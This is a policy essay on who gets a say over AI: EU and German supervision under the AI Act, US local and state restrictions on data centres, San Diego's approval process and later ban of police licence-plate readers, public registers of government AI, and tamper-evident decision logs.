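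Germany has had to settle the same question between its federal government and its sixteen states. Its constitution normally leaves the states to carry out federal law. Each state has its own privacy authority, and a company usually deals with the one where it is based, much as OpenAI deals with Ireland's. For the AI Act, the federal government's draft law gave the main role to the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecommunications and energy. Germany's data protection authorities, most of which belong to the states, had proposed in 2024 that they do the job instead.

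Germany's arguments over federal and state supervision of AI resemble those between Brussels and the national capitals. A federal agency can hire specialists that a small state could not afford, and it gives companies one office to deal with. But most German police forces belong to the states, so a federal supervisor of police AI would check tools that a state government chose for its own officers. The AI Act requires the supervisor of police AI to be a data protection authority or a body with equivalent independence.

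A German state has no direct channel to the EU's AI bodies. Germany has one seat on the AI Board, and its requests to the AI Office go through one national contact point. Bavarian officials worried about ChatGPT would have to persuade federal officials in Berlin or Bonn before anyone could ask the AI Office to look into it.

### Should Brussels or the capitals decide?

One argument for central supervision is that the same model serves all 27 countries, so 27 separate investigations would repeat the same tests and compete for the same few experts. The amending regulation justifies the AI Office's exclusive role by the "reach and impacts" of these systems and the need for coherent decisions. Under separate national supervision, a developer might have to satisfy one authority that wanted a filter and another that considered the filter a breach of users' rights.

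The GDPR provides a better argument than either of these. Its one-stop shop gave the leading role to the authority in the country a company chose for its European base, which for OpenAI was Ireland. People in the other 26 countries depend on an authority in a country whose government they did not elect and whose economy benefits from hosting the company. The Commission at least answers to a parliament that all of them elect, and a developer can't escape its supervision by moving its office.

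National authorities have shown they can act fast. After Italy's data protection authority intervened, OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country and restored it with new privacy controls four weeks later. The AI Office may take four months just to announce whether it will examine a similar complaint. It could move faster in an emergency, but the Act does not require it to.

National authorities may also be harder to pressure. The Act requires them to act independently and impartially, while the AI Office is part of the Commission, which also negotiates the EU's trade deals and promotes its AI industry. A foreign government that wanted to protect one of its developers could press the Commission on tariffs, but it would have little to offer a privacy regulator in Rome. The Commission's exposure to such pressure matters more because, under the AI Act, a national authority has no power of its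 own over the developer's chatbot if the AI Office refuses to act.

Letting any member state ban any chatbot permanently would be worse, because the most worried of the 27 governments could then impose a ban on its own people with weak evidence. Temporary national bans carry less of that risk. Lawmakers could borrow the GDPR's urgency rule and let a country restrict a developer's own chatbot for a few months while the AI Office considered the country's request. They would need to match the length of the ban to the AI Office's deadline, because a three-month ban would lapse a month before the office had to reply.

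## Local decisions on data centres

An American city council can often refuse permission for the data centres where developers train and run their models, although it cannot ban a frontier model, nor can an EU member state use the AI Act to ban one. The council doesn't have to show that a model is dangerous, since noise or heavy water use may be reason enough. Hundreds of American towns and counties have now restricted data centres, often because residents demanded it.

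### The permissions a large site needs

The developer of a large data centre usually needs suitably zoned land, water and a grid connection, and often seeks tax relief. Different bodies grant each of these.

City councils control zoning within their limits, and county boards usually control it elsewhere. In Marana, a town near Tucson, Arizona, a developer applied in October 2025 to rezone about 600 acres. The developer held a neighbourhood meeting in November, and the planning commission voted 6 to 0 in December to recommend approval. The town council approved the change unanimously a few weeks later, according to ABC15's *Two Southern Arizona data centers move forward*. A council member whose family owned part of the land did not attend.

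The council holds a consent right when land needs rezoning, because the developer cannot build if the council never votes. It has much less power when the land is already zoned for data centres.

A data centre's water can come from a city utility, or from a private well if the state permits one. A utility supplies the electricity, normally on terms that a state commission approves. State and local decisions can therefore conflict. In October 2026 Indiana's commission approved a $737.3 million plan to power a Google data centre, although at least 50 of the state's counties had restricted data centres, according to Indiana Public Media's *Over half of Indiana counties now restrict data centers* (2026).

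Tax relief often comes from the state as well. Texas gives up more than $1 billion a year in tax breaks for data-centre developers (IBTimes UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections*). A local government can stop a project by refusing one of these permissions only if the developer has no substitute for it.

### Project Blue in Tucson

Project Blue is a 290-acre data-centre campus outside Tucson. Its developer, Beale Infrastructure, needed Pima County to rezone and sell the land, and also wanted the city of Tucson to annex the site and supply water. Residents formed the No Desert Data Center Coalition before the county's rezoning vote in 2025 and urged both governments to reject the project, mainly because of the water and electricity it would use.

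The county rezoned the land for Project Blue, but in August 2025 the Tucson City Council voted unanimously against annexing the site and supplying it with city water (Dowd, *Project Blue protesters attempt to block vehicles at construction site*). Beale then dropped its plan to cool the servers with reclaimed water (KGUN 9, *Land prep begins for Project Blue construction*). In December, Beale promised the county an air-cooled system that recirculates the same water for years. The county completed the land sale on 24 December.

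In January 2026 Arizona's water department gave Beale another source of water by issuing permits for two wells, from which it can pump 96.5 acre-feet (about 31 million gallons) a year. According to the Arizona Daily Star's *Beale drilling two wells at Project Blue data center site*, Beale expects to use 17 to 22 acre-feet, so the permits allow more than four times the company's estimate.

Tucson's refusal probably cut the project's water use, but the project's wells draw on groundwater, whereas city officials had intended to supply treated wastewater in the long term. Air cooling also often uses more electricity, which was the residents' other main concern. The site stayed outside the city's jurisdiction.

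The city kept opposing the project with the powers it had left. Along with Arizona's attorney general and local organisers, it asked for a rehearing on the project's electricity agreement. In spring 2026 it discovered that a contractor was trucking city water to the site to control dust, so it revoked the contractor's water meter and demanded compensation in water credits. The county then cited the contractor for failing to control dust, and the contractor blamed the city for cutting off its water.

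None of this stopped construction. Beale says it could finish the first phase by the end of 2028 (Kunichoff, 2026, *Project Blue aims for 2028 finish as data center proposals multiply*). Beale also won the rezoning in Marana, so within months of Tucson's refusal it had county or town approval for two campuses in the area.

### Confidentiality agreements

Pima County had signed confidentiality agreements with private developers. Such agreements can prevent officials from telling voters who wants to build what. After the Project Blue dispute, the county supervisors limited how long new agreements could stay secret, but lawyers reportedly concluded that the limit could not apply to existing ones. A year later, *Another secret data center* (Ferguson, 2026) revealed that one of the older agreements concerned a previously unreported data centre near the town of Sahuarita. The supervisors were about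 to consider closing this gap for older agreements.

The coalition also claimed that the county had tried to hide the purpose of the Project Blue rezoning. A judge rejected the claim in spring 2026, and the coalition planned to appeal.

Secrecy weakens a consent right even when the council eventually votes in public, because it leaves residents little time to find independent advice. Residents of Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 940 people, learned of a $3 billion AI campus about three weeks before the council approved it in September 2025 (Freedom Bunker's *Out Of 45 Data Center Votes Across America, Exactly One* (2026), citing Fortune).

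An official can change the outcome of a data centre proposal by making it public. A startup asked the Seminole Nation of Oklahoma to sign a confidentiality agreement and a letter of intent for a data centre. A tribal council member told the public about the plan at an assembly in March 2026, and the council later voted 24 to 0 for a moratorium, according to Wilkins in *Seminole Nation Becomes First Indigenous Group to Ban Planet-Cooking Data Centers*.

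### How many projects have local governments stopped?

By October 2026 nearly 500 towns, cities and counties had banned or paused data centres, according to Denver7's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026). In a press release a month later, *2026 U.S. Midterm Elections to Slow New Data Center Construction* (2026), the consultancy ABI Research said more than 500 had restrictions or bans.

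These totals count a six-month pause the same as a permanent ban. They also include places like East Lyme, Connecticut, which banned data centres before anyone had announced a plan to build one there, according to Boston 25 News' *Across Connecticut, anxiety fuels data center backlash*.

Estimates of the investment lost vary widely. Relae, which tracks cancellations, found that community opposition had stopped 16 projects worth $64 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven projects a year earlier. Local governments formally denied seven of the 16, zoning bans ended four, and developers withdrew the other five (McLaren, *Data center cancellations double*, 2026). Heatmap Pro, a climate and energy news site's data service, estimated about $130 billion in cancellations for the same quarter. Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) notes that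 only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment, so Heatmap considers its figure too low.

A third tracker, Data Center Watch, counts delays as well as cancellations. Its report *Q1 2026* (2026) lists at least 75 projects blocked or delayed that quarter, worth about $130 billion. Data Center Watch belongs to 10a Labs, an AI intelligence firm. It sells its full reports and Heatmap Pro sells its data, so both have a commercial reason to emphasise local opposition, although that doesn't make their counts wrong. A bigger problem is that some projects might have failed anyway, for lack of power or money.

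The research firm SemiAnalysis checked moratoria against individual projects and reached a very different conclusion. It found that more than 300 moratoria were likely to delay only three projects, with a combined capacity of 2.3 gigawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* (2026). That is about 6% of the 38 gigawatts it expects to come online in the US in 2027. Most moratoria only stop officials from accepting new applications, so they don't affect approved projects, and many expire before a later project needs a permit. Michigan had 45 moratoria that affected almost no planned capacity. SemiAnalysis has an interest too, since it was defending its own forecast.

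The findings are compatible because the sources measured different things. SemiAnalysis examined how moratoria would affect capacity due soon, much of it already under construction. The other trackers include denials and withdrawals, often of early-stage proposals. ABI Research expects the 70 gigawatts under construction to go ahead mostly as planned, and sees the main risk in the 276 gigawatts still in planning. If this is right, local refusals will have most of their effect after 2027.

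### The November 2026 ballot measures

On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and chose new limits or requirements in 40 of them (National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026)). Other trackers give slightly different totals but agree that the industry won only once. More than half began as citizen initiatives, according to Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026).

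Ohio had 21 of the measures. In Sunbury, where Amazon planned a $2 billion data centre, more than 78% of voters backed a ban on sites larger than 25 megawatts. In Upper Sandusky, organisers collected signatures after being told they needed 155, then learned that the city charter required 212. They went out again in the last hours before the deadline and qualified with 229 (Common Dreams' *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping*).

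A measure in Kansas bans data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. The ban lasts ten years, and only another public vote can reverse it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026). This limit would not have stopped Project Blue in its present form, because Beale expects to use at most 20,000 gallons a day.

The table shows what happens under different local rules if the council takes no further action.

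| Local rule | Result if the council does nothing |
|---|---|
| The land needs rezoning | The developer cannot build |
| The land already allows data centres | The developer can build once it has its other permits |
| A temporary moratorium applies | The moratorium expires and applications resume |
| Voters have passed a ban that only voters can lift | The ban lasts for its full term |

A ban that only voters can lift protects residents from a council that changes its mind. It also makes bargaining harder, because the council cannot offer an exception in return for cleaner power or a payment.

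The industry's one win was in Harwood, where voters rejected a measure that would have required independent reviews and public hearings for large industrial projects, with 325 of 430 votes against. The vote is weak evidence of whether residents wanted the data centre. Construction of the AI campus had begun more than a year earlier, and opponents of the measure warned of higher taxes. One councillor worried that the developer might detach its site from the town, which would then lose the tax revenue.

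### State pauses and the Texas order

States can limit what these local votes achieve because cities and counties get their zoning powers from the state. State law often gives developers "vested rights" to finish a project under the rules that applied when they got approval, so a town may have to let a data centre open even after voting against it. Boundary changes can have a similar effect. Brownsville, Texas, removed the site of SpaceX's planned data centre from its city limits, so the city's moratorium does not apply there.

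Some states have instead stopped projects themselves. New York began a year-long halt on large new data centres in July 2026. On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott of Texas wrote to the state's Public Utility Commission and to ERCOT, which runs the main Texas grid, ordering a pause. Companies had asked ERCOT for 474 gigawatts of new power, more than five times the grid's record demand, and data centres made up about 90% of the requests.

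The order covered every data centre waiting for an ERCOT connection, whatever its size or purpose, including sites for cryptocurrency mining and cloud storage. It probably did not cover about 50 counties outside the ERCOT region, or sites that generate all their own power and never connect to the grid, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). Officials had to audit the projects before approving any more connections. Cobler (2026) reported in *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers* that by mid-August they planned to examine up to 300 projects.

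The letter required developers to disclose their ownership, public subsidies, expected power and water use, and plans to limit noise and other nuisances (Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026)). They did not have to disclose what AI models a site would train. Any project that failed to comply could be denied a connection. The pause lasted until the audit ended, so delays by officials hurt the developers.

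Abbott later told the state's environmental agency to issue no permits for data centres, even those outside the ERCOT queue. This also affected many sites with their own gas turbines, which generally need air permits. A law firm expected the pause on environmental permits to last until ERCOT finished its review in mid-December.

Abbott imposed both pauses without a legislative vote, and a governor could lift them the same way. *The midterms' biggest loser is a political lesson*, by Slade, Stockton and colleagues, reports that Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who promised an immediate statewide moratorium on new approvals and construction. Her moratorium would cover far more than Abbott's original order.

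The federal government has less say over private land. The White House's March framework for AI legislation would leave data-centre zoning to the states, and President Trump has relied partly on persuasion. He has said communities that reject data centres will become "backwards and poor", according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026).

Developers can avoid local councils by building on federal land, because local zoning generally does not bind the federal government on its own property. A company that leases federal land may still need state environmental permits and an outside supply of water or power. ABI Research expects large training clusters to move towards federal land, remote sites with their own power, and allied countries.

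### Tribal governments

Tribal governments decide whether to allow data centres on land that the tribe owns or that the federal government holds in trust for it. At a meeting in October 2026, members of the Cheyenne and Arapaho Tribes in Oklahoma voted 261 to 83 to ban data centres on tribal land for three years while the tribes study their effects. Any enrolled member over 18 could vote. The tribes' governor, Reggie Wassana, had argued that data centres would bring in money for payments to members (KGOU's *Cheyenne and Arapaho Tribes institute 3-year data center ban* (2026)).

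Some tribal bans cover more than most city moratoria. The Northern Cheyenne council's ban includes ongoing projects as well as future ones, according to *Data center developments banned by Northern Cheyenne Tribal Council* (Buffalo's Fire, 2026).

A tribe can lack control over data centres on much of its own reservation. The Cherokee Nation banned very large data centres on its own and trust land, but every active project of that kind inside its 14-county reservation is on non-tribal land. Cities and counties approve those projects, and the tribe can only ask for consultation. According to Tom's Hardware's *Cherokee Nation bans hyperscale data centers on its lands* (2026), most developers deliberately avoid the federal permits that would require them to consult the tribe.

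### Does refusing a building give people a say over AI?

Most local votes concern how a data centre affects its neighbours, and so do the rules. A 25-megawatt cap, for example, applies equally to a site that trains frontier models and one that stores photographs. In a Cherokee Nation survey of 1,593 citizens, 64% opposed large data centres on the reservation, while 73% used generative AI. A vote against a data centre is therefore poor evidence of what the voter thinks about AI models.

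Some opponents object to AI itself. The Seminole moratorium covers "the advancement of generative artificial intelligence technology" as well as data centres, and fears about jobs are part of the opposition in California, according to La Nación's *California cities pull the plug on data centers*. But a town that bans a data centre cannot stop its residents from using a model that runs elsewhere, or make the developer test that model more carefully.

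A developer also needs only one willing host for each site. If 100 counties had suitable land and each had an independent 95% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one agreed would be 99.4%. Counties copy one another, which lowers that chance, but the money on offer makes them more likely to agree. Marana's mayor, Jon Post, said his town "cannot be the community that ignores opportunities".

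Local opposition can win concessions. Amazon paid $427 million for a former university campus in Loudoun County, Virginia, and planned to build four data-centre buildings there. After residents objected and the county disputed what the zoning allowed, Amazon agreed never to build data centres on the site. It also promised the county 25 acres of land and $5 million for housing, according to Freedom Bunker's *Data Center Alley Goes Dark* (2026), which cites the Washington Post. The reported terms did not address the safety of AI models.

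Enough local refusals could slow frontier AI by making computing power scarcer. SemiAnalysis said it would worry about a strict statewide moratorium that also blocked sites with their own power. A shortage would affect careful and careless developers alike, and could strengthen the biggest companies, which can afford to build their own power plants. Owners of existing data centres could also charge higher rents.

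Supporters of local control argue that votes on data centres are the only binding votes on AI that most residents get. Local Progress' *No Buildout for Billionaires* (2026), a guide for local officials, presents the approval process as a way to resist large technology companies' growing control over the economy and daily life. Trey Dockendorf, who helped organise the Sunbury campaign, said the ban gave residents "more of a say" over their city, according to Common Dreams.

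The alternatives to local votes on data centres are weak. Citizen panels on AI have mostly given advice, the state frontier laws do not let officials veto a model's release, and Congress has not passed a frontier law. Sunbury's voters, by contrast, changed what Amazon may build in their city. But Slade and colleagues count only about 266,000 votes across the local measures, a tiny fraction of the number of people who use frontier models.

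The local campaigns may matter more through the politicians they help to elect. Slade and colleagues, who write for a media organisation sympathetic to the campaigns, found that at least 47 winning candidates for Congress had supported a federal moratorium on data centres. Congress, unlike a town, could impose one nationwide. But unless the moratorium also restricted existing data centres, developers could keep training models in them and release those models without anyone's permission.

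## City votes and public registers for government AI

A city council can usually decide whether its own police or benefits office may use an AI system, but it cannot stop a developer from releasing a frontier model. Most of the systems that councils have voted on are not frontier models, and many are much simpler, such as cameras that read licence plates. These votes are still the longest record of local governments consenting to AI or refusing it, and public registers are the longest record of governments listing the AI they use.

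In 2020, San Diego was drafting a surveillance ordinance modelled largely on Oakland's, and Seattle, San Francisco and several other places already had their own, according to a city attorney's report attached to the San Diego Office of the Independent Budget Analyst's *Fiscal Impacts Associated with Proposed Surveillance Ordinance* (2022). San Diego has since approved many surveillance technologies, missed its own deadlines and, in November 2026, banned its police from using licence-plate readers.

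### San Diego's approval steps

The ordinance grew out of a dispute over streetlights. In 2016 the city installed lights with cameras to monitor traffic, and two years later police began using the footage to investigate crimes. After intense criticism the city turned the cameras off in 2020, according to KPBS's *San Diego City Council extends deadline for approval of city's surveillance technology* (2023). The council passed the Transparent and Responsible Use of Surveillance Technology (TRUST) ordinance in August 2022. The City of San Diego's *Ordinance Number O-21762* (2024) contains the later amendments. If the police want a new kind of camera, the process has five steps:

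1. The department holds a public meeting in every council district where it would use the cameras. In practice it often holds one meeting and broadcasts it to the other districts, according to Axios' *How San Diego gets surveillance tech approved* (2026).
2. It writes an impact report and a use policy. The report covers costs, risks to civil liberties, alternatives and other cities' experience. The policy sets out who may see the data and how long the city keeps it.
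3. The Privacy Advisory Board, a panel of volunteers, reviews both documents. It can support the proposal, suggest changes, object or take no position. If it does nothing for 90 days, the department can go to the council anyway.
4. The council votes. It may approve the cameras only if the benefits outweigh the costs, the use will safeguard civil rights, and no effective alternative costs less and intrudes less.
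5. By 1 February each year the department reports on how it used the cameras, who else received the data, what complaints came in and what any audits found. The council then decides whether to keep, change or rescind the policy.

At step 4 the council has a right of consent, because the police cannot use the cameras if the council never votes. The only exception is an emergency, when staff must report the use immediately and stop once the danger has passed. For technology that the city already had in September 2022, the council has four meetings from the date it first considers the item to approve it. If it does not, the city must stop using the technology.

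Once the council has approved a policy, the default reverses, and the policy stays in force until the council changes it. The annual review therefore gives the council something closer to a veto. The mayor can also veto a council decision to withdraw permission, and an override takes six of the nine members, so he can keep a technology with the support of only four.

Residents can also enforce the ordinance. If the city monitors someone in material violation of it, that person can sue for at least $1,000, but the city first gets 30 days to correct the problem.

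The ordinance does not cover software that police use to analyse data from approved or exempt surveillance technology. If officers fed footage from approved cameras to a frontier model, they could argue that the model did not need a separate council vote. Opponents could reply that the council must still approve any use that the cameras' existing policy does not describe.

### Backlogs and exemptions

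The city underestimated the work and budgeted for one full-time post to run the whole process. In 2021 its departments listed about 400 technologies that might need approval, more than half of them in the police department. The Office of the Independent Budget Analyst thought the police and the city attorney's office might ask for one or two extra staff, at $100,000 to $150,000 a year each.

The ordinance originally gave departments a year to get their existing tools approved. With two months left, none of the more than 300 tools had completed the process, according to La Jolla Light's *San Diego extends its deadline to review more than 300 surveillance technologies* (2023). The tools included the emergency dispatch system and the GPS devices that refuse collectors use. The council could not realistically switch these off, so it extended the deadline to September 2026. When missing a deadline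 would shut down emergency dispatch, the council is under more pressure to extend it than staff are to meet it. Mayor Todd Gloria had wanted to abolish the deadline, and the community groups that helped write the ordinance proposed the three extra years as a compromise.

In 2024 the council also narrowed the ordinance by exempting security cameras at public facilities, a police database that US Customs and Border Protection can also use, and city staff working on federal task forces, according to Courthouse News. *Provision in Megabill Could Lead to More Surveillance in SF* (Bultman, 2026) reports that a large bill before San Francisco's Board of Supervisors in July 2026 included a provision that would reduce oversight of surveillance technology.

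San Diego's Privacy Advisory Board has had trouble keeping up with its reviews. According to its *Smart Streetlights Update* (2024), it did not meet between May and 19 September 2024, a gap longer than the 90 days after which a department can bypass it. In December 2025 the city council approved policies for 54 existing police technologies in one evening (Times of San Diego, 2025), and members spent much of that evening on licence-plate readers. In April 2026 the board postponed its review of the annual reports on the 54 technologies, while staff expected to bring it at least 24 more technologies by September, according to its minutes (San Diego Privacy Advisory Board, 2026).

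The board has also found weaknesses in compliance. In its November 2025 memo, *PAB Review and Recommendation of the San Diego Police Department's Amended 2025*, it noted that the city had no paid professional privacy staff. Nobody at the city appeared to be reading the security audits of Flock Safety, the company that runs the licence-plate system. The audit report that Flock supplied did not cover privacy.

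### How San Diego came to refuse

The board unanimously recommended rejecting the licence-plate readers in June 2023, partly because it saw too few safeguards against unauthorised access. The council approved them that August by 7 votes to 2 (Sridhar, 2023, *San Diego City Council approves return of Smart Streetlights, license plate readers*). In November 2025 the board supported continued use on several conditions, including a written assurance from Flock that no undisclosed party had seen the data. The council then renewed its approval by 5 votes to 3.

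Oakland followed a similar course. Its privacy commission voted 4 to 2 against a police camera proposal in October 2025, and a council committee split 2 to 2, according to Piedmont Exedra. The full council approved an expanded camera network in December (Gokhale 2025, *Oakland City Council votes to expand police camera network*). The advisory boards in both cities gave opponents better arguments and got some policies improved, but neither could block a purchase.

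In June 2026 San Diego's council still would not cut the $2 million a year it spent on the license plate readers. Two members changed their minds that autumn. One cited fear of immigration raids. The other, Raul Campillo, withdrew his support after a Voice of San Diego reporter revealed that police had used the readers in an internal investigation. Investigators had tracked the cars of an officer and a domestic violence victim they suspected he was in a relationship with. The department confirmed using the readers in at least six internal investigations, according to KPBS's *San Diego City Council votes to remove ALPR cameras and Smart Streetlights*.

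Campillo's switch gave opponents the six votes needed to override a veto, and the mayor promised not to use one. On 16 November the council voted unanimously to withdraw permission. The ban covers licence-plate readers from any company, so the police cannot change supplier as Reno did when it replaced Flock with Axon. However, the cameras are part of a separate streetlight contract, so they stay up until the city agrees terms for removing them (KPBS's *City Council withdraws SDPD's Flock authorization, but cameras remain* (2026)).

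The police deny any misuse and say the cameras have helped solve 941 cases and recover 689 stolen vehicles since 2023. These figures don't show how many cases officers would have solved without the cameras, and the board had already asked for more context. When the police reported that the cameras had assisted in 11 homicide cases, for example, the board asked how many homicides the city had in a year.

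The annual review gave the council a scheduled chance to refuse, which a city without an ordinance might not have had. But the decisive information came from a journalist. A council member asked the police chief why nobody had told the council that officers could track people not suspected of a crime, and the chief said he did not know.

### How outside agencies searched Flock's cameras

Flock's cameras photograph passing cars, and its software turns the pictures into records that police can search by plate, time and place. More than 6,000 agencies use the system, according to Axios' *San Diego approves continued license plate reader use* (2025). Each city formally controls its own data, but an agency can open its database to others on the network. California law bars police from sharing plate data with federal or out-of-state agencies. San Diego's rules are stricter and allow access only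 on request and for specific crimes.

Outsiders got around these limits in several ways, most simply through a wrong setting. When San Diego's system started in late 2023, other California agencies could search it for almost three weeks and did so nearly 13,000 times (Times of San Diego (2025)). Police chief Scott Wahl said the vendor had not switched on the mode that prevents sharing and that an audit caught the error within two weeks (ABC 10News' *San Diego Police Chief Wahl defends license plate camera readers*). The department described the episode to the board and the council in a June 2025 memo, well over a year later.

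Redwood City's settings were wrong for longer. Unauthorised agencies and Flock employees searched its database at least 99 times in two years, according to The Almanac. Neither the police nor Flock could determine whether the searches had returned images from the city's cameras.

Police have also shared data deliberately. San Diego's department reported that it had given data to federal and out-of-state agencies in "a few serious cases", none of them about immigration (San Diego Police Department's *Revised Annual Report Automated License Plate Recognition (ALPR)* (2025)). It stopped doing so in May 2025 after guidance from the state justice department. KPBS's *City Council committee votes to end San Diego's use of Flock ALPR* (2026) describes much broader sharing, in which such agencies could access the database for months. No one has publicly reconciled the two accounts. The difference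 matters because a city that hands over data case by case can record a reason each time.

San Francisco's case is the hardest to prevent. Its police had authorised the Northern California Regional Intelligence Center, a California agency, to search the city's data. *San Francisco Police Cuts Off Proxied License Plate Queries* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the center ran 299 searches in about a year on behalf of federal or out-of-state agencies. Flock replied that nothing in its system had failed, because authorised users had made the searches (Piedmont Exedra, 2026). That is true in a narrow sense, but the system did not protect residents because it checked who was searching and could not detect on whose behalf.

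The risk of data being passed on improperly grows quickly with the number of partners. If a city shares data with 100 agencies, and each independently has a 1% chance per year of passing some of it on improperly, there is a 63% chance that at least one will do so in a given year. The council approves the cameras only once, and how well the policy works after that depends on the least careful partner.

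Much of this came to light through public records and audits. CalMatters, a news organisation, obtained a log of searches in Riverside County and the reasons for them. More than 100 searches were logged with a code that its reporter took to mean Homeland Security Investigations, a federal agency, according to KPBS. San Francisco's police found the 299 searches in a routine audit in May 2026. It was at least the second breach there. Out-of-state agencies had accessed the city's data 1.6 million times in 2024 and 2025, according to a San Francisco Standard report that Mission Local (2026) cites.

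### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Some cities kept their cameras and tightened the rules. In March 2026 San José cut the time it keeps data from a year to 30 days and banned cameras outside abortion clinics and places of worship. Agencies that want to search its database must now give a case number and the type of crime, according to *San Jose restricts use of license plate readers*. The American Civil Liberties Union of Northern California, which is suing the city, wants it to require a warrant as well. Requiring a case number would have done little to stop searches like those in San Francisco, because an agency searching on someone else's behalf can still supply one.

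Santa Clara County, Los Altos Hills and Mountain View ended their Flock contracts in early 2026. The Los Angeles police dropped Flock in July, although they still had other suppliers (Balc (2026), in *After Flock Safety backlash, San Diego could become largest city to shut*).

States acted against cities as well as the company. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the city of El Cajon in October 2025 for giving out-of-state agencies access. Flock paused its pilot programmes with federal agencies in August 2025, after Illinois officials found that Customs and Border Protection could access the state's data. Flock says its customers control who sees their data, but a class action filed in February 2026 alleges that the company itself broke California law by sharing it (KTVU's *SFPD audit shows Flock cameras accessed on behalf of federal, out-of-state agencies*).

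San Diego's ban applies only within the city. Chula Vista keeps licence plate data for a year and Escondido for two, so a San Diego resident who drives to either still leaves a record that San Diego's council cannot delete. To protect its residents outside the city, a council would need an agreement with its neighbours or a state law.

### Public registers of government AI

An ordinance like San Diego's produces extensive documentation on each technology, while a public register is a searchable list with the same fields for every system. Amsterdam and Helsinki launched the first well-known AI registers in September 2020, using a platform from the Finnish company Saidot. Each entry explained what a system did, what data it used, and how staff supervised it. National governments later built larger versions.

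| Register | Legal force | Entries at a dated count | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam and Helsinki | Voluntary | A handful each at launch in 2020 | Each city chose which systems to list |
| Dutch Algorithm Register | Voluntary, with government pressure on ministries | About 1,000 in 2025 | Most central government AI, when auditors checked in 2024 |
| UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | Compulsory for central departments as a matter of policy, not statute | 33 in January 2025 | Many systems in use, and exempt ones such as those for national security |
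| US federal use-case inventory | Required by statute and White House policy | More than 1,700 in December 2024 | Intelligence and national security systems, and details of many others |
| EU database of high-risk systems | Required by the AI Act | No compulsory entries until December 2027 | Police, migration and border systems, which go in a non-public part |

The registers all cover what a system is for and who is responsible for it. The Dutch register also covers the legal basis, the British standard covers technical details and known risks, and the American inventory covers whether an agency built or bought the system. In the EU database, a public body that uses a high-risk system will have to summarise its assessment of the system's effects on people's rights.

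The number of entries in a register is a poor guide to how open a government is, because governments differ in size and in what they count as one system. San Diego's count fell from about 400 technologies in 2021 to a little over 300 in 2023, and the first list had included duplicates and exempt items. Comparing a register with a separate count is more useful. The Netherlands Court of Audit did this in October 2024 by asking central government bodies what AI they used. They reported 433 systems, about 5% of which were in the register.

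Legal requirements have not guaranteed good entries either. In December 2023, the US Government Accountability Office found that 15 of the 20 agencies reporting AI uses had submitted incomplete or inaccurate data for the federal inventories. In Britain, a parliamentary committee criticised the count of 33 in March 2025, a year after the standard became compulsory for departments. Officials do not face fines for leaving systems out of either list.

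A more important limit for democratic oversight is that the registers describe systems in use but rarely record who approved them, who objected, or what a government considered and rejected. A resident of Amsterdam could look up how a parking algorithm works without learning whether any elected official had voted for it.

### What a decision record should hold

A better record would start from the decision. Suppose a city wants to use a frontier model to draft letters to people who have applied for housing benefit. An entry could look like this:

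| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| System and version | The supplier's name for the model, the exact dated version, and the city databases it can open |
| Decision-maker | City council, by 6 votes to 3 on 4 May 2027, with each member's vote |
| Legal basis | The section of the city code that requires the vote |
| Evidence | Error rates on 2,000 past applications, broken down by language, and the name of the tester |
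| Conditions | A caseworker approves every letter, and the model may not recommend refusing a claim |
| Dissent | The reasons of the three opponents and of any advisory board that objected |
| Expiry | 30 April 2028, when use stops unless the council renews it |
| Who else has access | The supplier's support staff and the cloud host; any other agency needs a new vote |

San Diego's experience especially supports the last three fields. Its board objected to weak safeguards in June 2023, months before outside agencies ran nearly 13,000 searches. If dissent is easy to find, voters can check later who was right. An expiry date would make the annual review a consent right again, since the council would have to vote to continue. The access field would make a city decide about each partner separately, which few cities did with Flock.

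The evidence field could list the safety framework that a frontier developer publishes under state law, but it covers the developer's general precautions, not how well the model handles benefit letters. If a citizen panel had advised the council, its report would belong in the field too.

The first difficulty is secrecy, since a full description of a fraud-detection system might help people evade it. San Diego's ordinance allows officials to leave out confidential information and brief the council on cybersecurity in private. A decision record could also leave out confidential information, provided that it named each missing field, the legal ground for withholding it, and the officials who had read the full version. Voters could then at least see how much their council had approved without seeing. A covert investigation might justify withholding a whole entry until a set publication date.

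Suppliers will also object that publication would expose trade secrets. Most of the fields contain none, because a version name, a vote and an expiry date do not show how a model works. Test results are more contentious, since a supplier may not want competitors to see them. A city has the most leverage before it signs, when it can make publication a condition of the contract. In San Diego, any non-disclosure agreement that conflicts with the ordinance is void, and the city must publish its surveillance contracts as far as the law permits.

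Frequent updates are the most awkward problem. If a supplier changes its model every six weeks, San Diego's board could still be within its 90-day review period when the second update arrives. A council that voted on every version would either fall behind or approve updates without reviewing them.

The council could instead approve a range of versions and set the events that require a new vote. City staff would rerun the same 2,000 applications after every update and publish the result. The system would be suspended if its error rate exceeded the level the council had accepted, or if it was connected to a new database or opened to a new outside user. This relies on the supplier announcing its updates, so the contract should also forbid unannounced changes. San Diego already asks departments to report updates that expand a technology's capabilities, but only once a year.

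### What tamper-evident logs can prove

A city that keeps its own records can also alter them. A tamper-evident log makes such changes detectable by using a hash function, which turns any text into a short code. Changing one letter produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same code.

In the simplest version, each entry's code also depends on the code before it:

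*h_i* = *H*(*h_(i−1)*, *entry_i*)

Here *H* is the hash function, *entry_i* is the new record and *h_(i−1)* is the previous code. If an official rewrites entry 40 of 100, the code for that entry changes, and so do the codes for the sixty entries after it. Anyone who saved the latest code beforehand can see that it no longer matches the one in the register.

The protection fails if the city holds the only saved copy, because it can then rewrite the entry and recalculate everything after it. The city therefore has to send the latest code regularly to organisations outside its control, such as a newspaper, a university and a neighbouring city. They should also compare codes with each other, in case the city keeps two versions of the log and shows them to different recipients.

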